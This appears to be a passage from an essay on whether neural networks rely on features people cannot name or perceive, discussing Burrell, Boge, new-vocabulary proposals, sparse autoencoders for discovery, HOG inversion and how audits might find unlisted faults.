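Even then, "stating what it relies on" does not always require a name. An unlisted feature is easy to state once somebody has noticed it. If a feature has no name, an auditor can describe it with a set of examples and remove its direction from the activations to see whether the output changes.

Imperceptible features are harder to deal with individually, but a single statement can cover a whole class of them. Proving that no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel alters the answer would rule out dependence on any pattern that such changes can reverse, including patterns nobody has identified. A failed search for a change that alters the answer isn't proof, but methods exist that can prove the statement for some networks. The statement also doesn't cover hidden information that survives small changes. For example, networks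 could still predict race from heavily blurred X-rays.

### Complexity and unfamiliar features

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced one form of opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimization in many dimensions and the scale at which people reason and interpret. She argued that a learning algorithm simple enough to follow almost completely probably won't be very useful, because useful models are unavoidably complex.

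Burrell's complaint could apply even to a network in which every feature had a familiar name. Suppose a classifier used 40 features, all as ordinary as "dog ear" and "wheel". If the effect of each feature depended on each of the others, there would be 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs to consider, before counting groups of three. The classifier would be hard to understand even with these familiar features, and unfamiliar ones would make it harder.

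The philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2022 that deep networks are opaque in two ways. People may not know how training shapes the network or what the network has learned to use in the data. He considers the second kind of opacity specific to deep learning. Scientists who write a computer simulation begin with concepts of the thing they are simulating, whereas a network can find a useful pattern that none of its builders has thought of.

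One of Boge's examples comes from particle physics. In 2018, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek used simulated data to study how a network recognizes signs of a hypothetical particle. To find out which measured quantities it used, they removed the information in one quantity at a time by giving the events different weights. Suppose mass is the quantity, and the data contain these events:

| | High mass | Low mass |
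|---|---|---|
| Events with the particle | 80 | 20 |
| Events without it | 20 | 80 |

The method weights each event by one divided by the number of events in its box. The 80 events in the first box get a weight of 1/80 each, and the 20 in the next get 1/20 each. Every box then has a total weight of 1, so mass no longer helps to tell the two kinds of event apart. If a network can still do so, it must be using something else. For one version of the hypothetical particle, the network could no longer tell the events apart once mass was removed. For another, it kept some of its ability until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles of the outgoing particles.

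The physicists could name everything that mattered because they understood the simulated data and knew which quantities to try. Boge is concerned about cases where nobody knows what to try. He thinks scientists are most likely to get stuck when a network trained without labels predicts something unexpected during exploratory research, and understanding it would require a radical change of concepts, as quantum theory did. DINOv2 also learned without labels, but the features researchers have identified in it are much less foreign. "Not the object, but the object exists" is an odd thing to detect, but it combines familiar ideas.

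Boge mainly asks whether networks can help scientists understand the world, not whether people can check a classifier. As he describes Sullivan's view, the obstacle to understanding is uncertainty about how a model connects to empirical evidence, rather than opacity itself. He replies that this account is incomplete. More measurements like those Delavari and colleagues made on retinas could remove much of the difficulty if Sullivan is right, but if Boge is right, scientists may also have to form a new concept before they know what to measure.

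### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words to understand AI systems. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. Calling something a "sentiment neuron" encourages researchers to assume that it matches what people mean by sentiment, while a new word would remind them that it probably doesn't. A good example from vision is CLIP's "Africa neuron", whose name fits only its strongest activations.

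They say a useful new word has to be general enough to reuse and precise enough to be informative. Vision researchers have already coined several words that meet this standard. "Elsewhere feature", for example, applies to rabbits, foxes and cats, and readers can learn from it where to expect activity.

Hewitt and colleagues also respond to two reasons people give for thinking new words are unnecessary. One is the expectation that larger models will come to share human concepts. They reply that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that machines that outperform people will have concepts people lack. The other is the hope for a complete map of a network's features and connections. They reply that biologists have mapped the entire nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and the map was not enough to understand the worm.

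Their best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts is an earlier study of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that went beyond known human play and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. The players were therefore able to learn concepts that had been outside their vocabulary. The study suggests that the set of concepts people can state is not fixed, but that some machine concepts may be accessible only to experts.

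### What the new words did

To try out their proposal, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model, Gemma. A language model represents each word as a vector, called its embedding. The researchers trained only the embedding E_w of the new word w and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example consists of a prompt x containing the new word, a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Training looks for the embedding that minimizes the average of

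L(x, y_c, y_r)

where the loss L is lower when the model favours the preferred response. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

In one of their three demonstrations of the method, they replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1000 words". Gemma never met the length requirements on the test prompts with "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word.

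The researchers used another new word to request variety. To test it, they had Gemma repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9 and measured how likely it was to hit a randomly chosen target. Random guessing would succeed within ten guesses 69 percent of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Without the word, Gemma succeeded only about 20 percent of the time even after 100 guesses, because it nearly always guessed 5 or 7. Guessing only those two numbers would succeed at most 2/9 of the time, or 22 percent. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and greatly improved its success rate.

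The third word was meant to capture the kind of response Gemma rates as good. Gemma generated several answers to each prompt and scored them, and the researchers used its highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the preferred and rejected ones. When they later asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. A request for an extremely good tiramisu recipe produced an effusive answer, and a request for an extremely bad one produced a refusal.

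The first two demonstrations teach a human idea to a machine. Only the third goes from machine to person, which is the direction that matters for the opacity objection. It is a weak test because the difference in scores is small and the researchers could describe what they saw in ordinary words like "effusive". None of the demonstrations used a vision model or a feature that people had tried and failed to describe. An embedding that makes a model behave a certain way doesn't teach a person what the new word means. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a useful new word should refer to something just beyond what people already understand.

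They also concede that any concept may be describable at length in existing words. They object that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. This is a good reason to coin words, but a safety inspector can work with a paragraph-long description, and the concession weakens the claim that people can't state what lies outside their vocabulary.

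### Using a network for discovery

It is also uncertain how much networks rely on features that people can't state. There is strong evidence that networks learn unlisted features, but the evidence for unnamed ones is weaker, because researchers have often found a name after looking more closely. Some of the directions that remain unnamed may come from the SAE rather than the network. Networks can learn to classify from non-robust features, but nobody has measured how much large networks ordinarily depend on information that people don't see. Schubert and colleagues offered high-low frequency detectors as evidence that people can understand features they would never have guessed.

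A philosophical reply to the objection is that people don't always need to understand how a network reached a conclusion. Duede (2022) argues that philosophers are more pessimistic than scientists about AI in science because they have paid too little attention to how scientists use it. He separates the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which someone establishes that it is true. He uses two cases from the scientific literature to argue that an opaque network can lead scientists to a significant result that they can still justify.

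The research on retinas follows this pattern. Researchers used a network to identify possible differences between men's and women's eyes, then confirmed some of them by measurement. Those measurements are good evidence whether or not anyone understands the network.

Duede's argument doesn't help when the network's output is the final decision. If a hospital discharges a patient because a network found no pneumonia, nobody makes a separate measurement to justify the discharge. The hospital must rely on the network's track record, and proponents of the opacity objection doubt that this is enough.

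### Known and unknown concepts

If features are hard to anticipate, people could look for them with a tool that doesn't need a list of them in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), three of whom also wrote the theory of atomic features, recommend SAEs for this purpose in *Position*. They were responding to disappointing results with language models. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that those using SAE features did no better than those using the model's own activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that several simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did. After such results, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

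Peng and colleagues point out that in all these tests, somebody had already chosen the concept. An SAE has no natural advantage there, because its reconstruction of an activation can't contain more information than the activation itself. Its advantage is in supplying candidate concepts. Someone who wants to know what makes people click on a headline can train an SAE on headlines, pick the features that best predict clicks, and describe what those features have in common. People can then test that description as a hypothesis without the SAE, by labelling headlines directly. A feature that misses some cases would make a poor detector, but it may still lead to the right hypothesis.

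One such search examined the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots. It found that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject those that emphasized environmental sustainability. An auditor might have thought to check for toxicity, but would have been less likely to think of sustainability.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it in advance as the answer to the question. Such a concept may be familiar once it appears. Their proposal is therefore a good response to unlisted features, but a weaker one to the other kinds. In the usual procedure, a language model describes each feature and researchers test how well the description fits. A feature that nobody can describe will score poorly, so researchers are likely to discard it before examining what it does. In vision models, the procedure could also name an imperceptible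 feature after something visible that often appears with it.

Peng and colleagues mention two objections to their view. The first is that the most important problems involve known concepts, such as making a model less sycophantic, so a tool for finding unknown ones matters less. The second is that their division between known and unknown concepts is too neat, since SAEs may yet prove useful for known ones, and they cite several encouraging results of that kind. Their evidence comes mostly from text, though the butterfly study by Beattie and colleagues suggests that a similar search can work for images.

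### Were hand-designed features transparent?

The opacity objection also assumes that people could understand and check a system built from hand-designed features. In *HOGgles*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013) tested a similar assumption for HOG, the histogram of oriented gradients. They began by admitting that vision researchers often couldn't explain why their object detectors failed. One detector, for example, had confidently identified a patch of sea water as a car. Some researchers blamed such failures on the features, others on the training images, and many on the learning algorithm.

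To see what the detector had to work with, the researchers turned HOG numbers back into pictures. Many images produce the same HOG numbers, so no formula can recover the original. They looked instead for a plausible image x whose HOG numbers φ(x) are close to the given numbers y. Their best method for producing recognizable pictures was a form of dictionary learning. It learned about a thousand pairs, each consisting of an image pattern uₖ and a matching set of HOG numbers vₖ. Given y, it finds coefficients αₖ, mostly zero, such that

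y ≈ Σ αₖvₖ

and then draws the picture

x = Σ αₖuₖ

If the HOG numbers are roughly 2v₁ + v₅, for example, the picture is 2u₁ + u₅.

In the reconstruction, the patch of sea water looked like a car. Reconstructions also explained other mistakes, such as a person detector responding to cherries and a chair detector responding to buses. In each case, HOG had discarded the details that would have revealed the mistake. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the features caused these errors, and that a better learning algorithm or more training images would probably not have prevented them.

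They also found that HOG can bring out details that people don't see but a detector could use. In a photograph of a man in a dark room, the background looked black, but the reconstruction showed the structure of a wall, a lamp post and a chair. HOG divides out the overall strength of the gradients, so a very faint edge can count almost as much as a strong one.

Even specialists had trouble reading HOG. The researchers asked people which of 20 kinds of object each of 2,000 image patches showed. Computer vision PhD students at MIT were right 23 percent of the time with the standard diagram of the HOG numbers, compared with 5 percent for guessing. People recruited online were right 19 percent of the time with the same diagram and 38 percent with the reconstructions.

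In another test, 25 people judged each of about 5,000 patches per category from reconstructions alone. The researchers compared the participants' average judgments with an automatic detector's output, scoring both by average precision, where 1 is perfect.

| Category | People viewing reconstructions | Detector using HOG |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Cat | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Car | 0.83 | 0.87 |
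| Person | 0.69 | 0.79 |

People who saw the original patches scored 0.96 for chairs, so HOG, or at least the reconstructions, had lost a lot of information. Vondrick and colleagues treat people as ideal learners and take their scores as a guide to the best any detector could do with HOG. But the detector beat people on cars and persons, so the human scores can't be a strict limit. The reconstructions may also look more like cars than they should, since the method learned its patterns from real photographs. When the researchers computed HOG on a reconstruction and inverted it again, the picture lost some fine detail but otherwise changed little, which suggests that the distortion was limited.

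These results weaken the comparison the objection depends on. Engineers could explain each step of HOG, but they couldn't tell from those steps that sea water would look like a car. Complicated inference also isn't limited to deep networks. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) distinguishes opacity about how a model reaches its outputs from opacity about how training produced the model. People commonly attribute the first kind to other learning methods too, including some that engineers used with hand-designed features.

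Hand-designed features still have one advantage, which is that engineers can use their formulas to prove that a detector ignores certain information. For example, a detector using only HOG ignores which side of an edge is darker, whatever its classifier has learned. For a network, researchers usually have to test for such a property, and the test covers only the images they try. Reading the network's weights can provide similar knowledge, but researchers have done this thoroughly for only a few families of features.

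### What a checklist leaves out

A checklist audit tests a network for particular faults, such as different error rates for men and women or reliance on marks that a scanner leaves on X-rays. Passing is weak evidence about other faults, because the list contains faults that somebody thought of rather than a random sample of possible faults. Because of earlier incidents, an auditor could have thought to check CLIP for its link between dark-skinned people and gorillas, but might never have thought to check for other associations. A checklist can also give false reassurance about the items on it, since a concept score can be correct on every image and still leak other information.

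An auditor therefore also needs to search without a list. The auditor could train an SAE on the network's activations, rank the features by how much they contribute to the network's decisions, and examine the highest ones, including any that are hard to describe. For each suspicious feature, the auditor would then change the image or remove the feature and measure the effect. The results that Peng and colleagues discuss suggest using a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a fault already on the list, and an SAE to suggest new ones. To look for imperceptible features, the auditor would also have to alter images in ways people can't see.

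Nobody knows how much a search for a model's features would miss. A search of CLIP's individual neurons didn't find one for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognize the city. A sparse autoencoder can find directions that don't show up in single neurons, but it leaves some of the model's activations unexplained and may find different directions when retrained.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second. Auditors could do the same with two separate searches for features that affect decisions. If the first finds 40, the second finds 30, and 12 appear in both, the second search has found 12/40, or 30 percent, of the first search's features. If it also found 30 percent of all such features, the total would be 30/0.3 = 100, of which the two searches together have found 58. But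 this works only if the searches are independent and every feature is equally easy to find. Two SAEs will tend to find the same conspicuous features and miss the same obscure ones, so the estimate would probably be too low. It would also leave out features that neither method can detect.

The physicists' method of removing known information is another way to look for gaps. A hospital could weight its X-rays so that the type of scanner no longer predicts disease, then train a new network on the weighted images. If that network did no better than guessing, the scanner would account for everything it could have learned. In practice, the network would probably still do well, because the X-rays also show the patients' lungs. The hospital could not tell how much of the remaining accuracy came from the lungs and how much from something that nobody had thought to remove.
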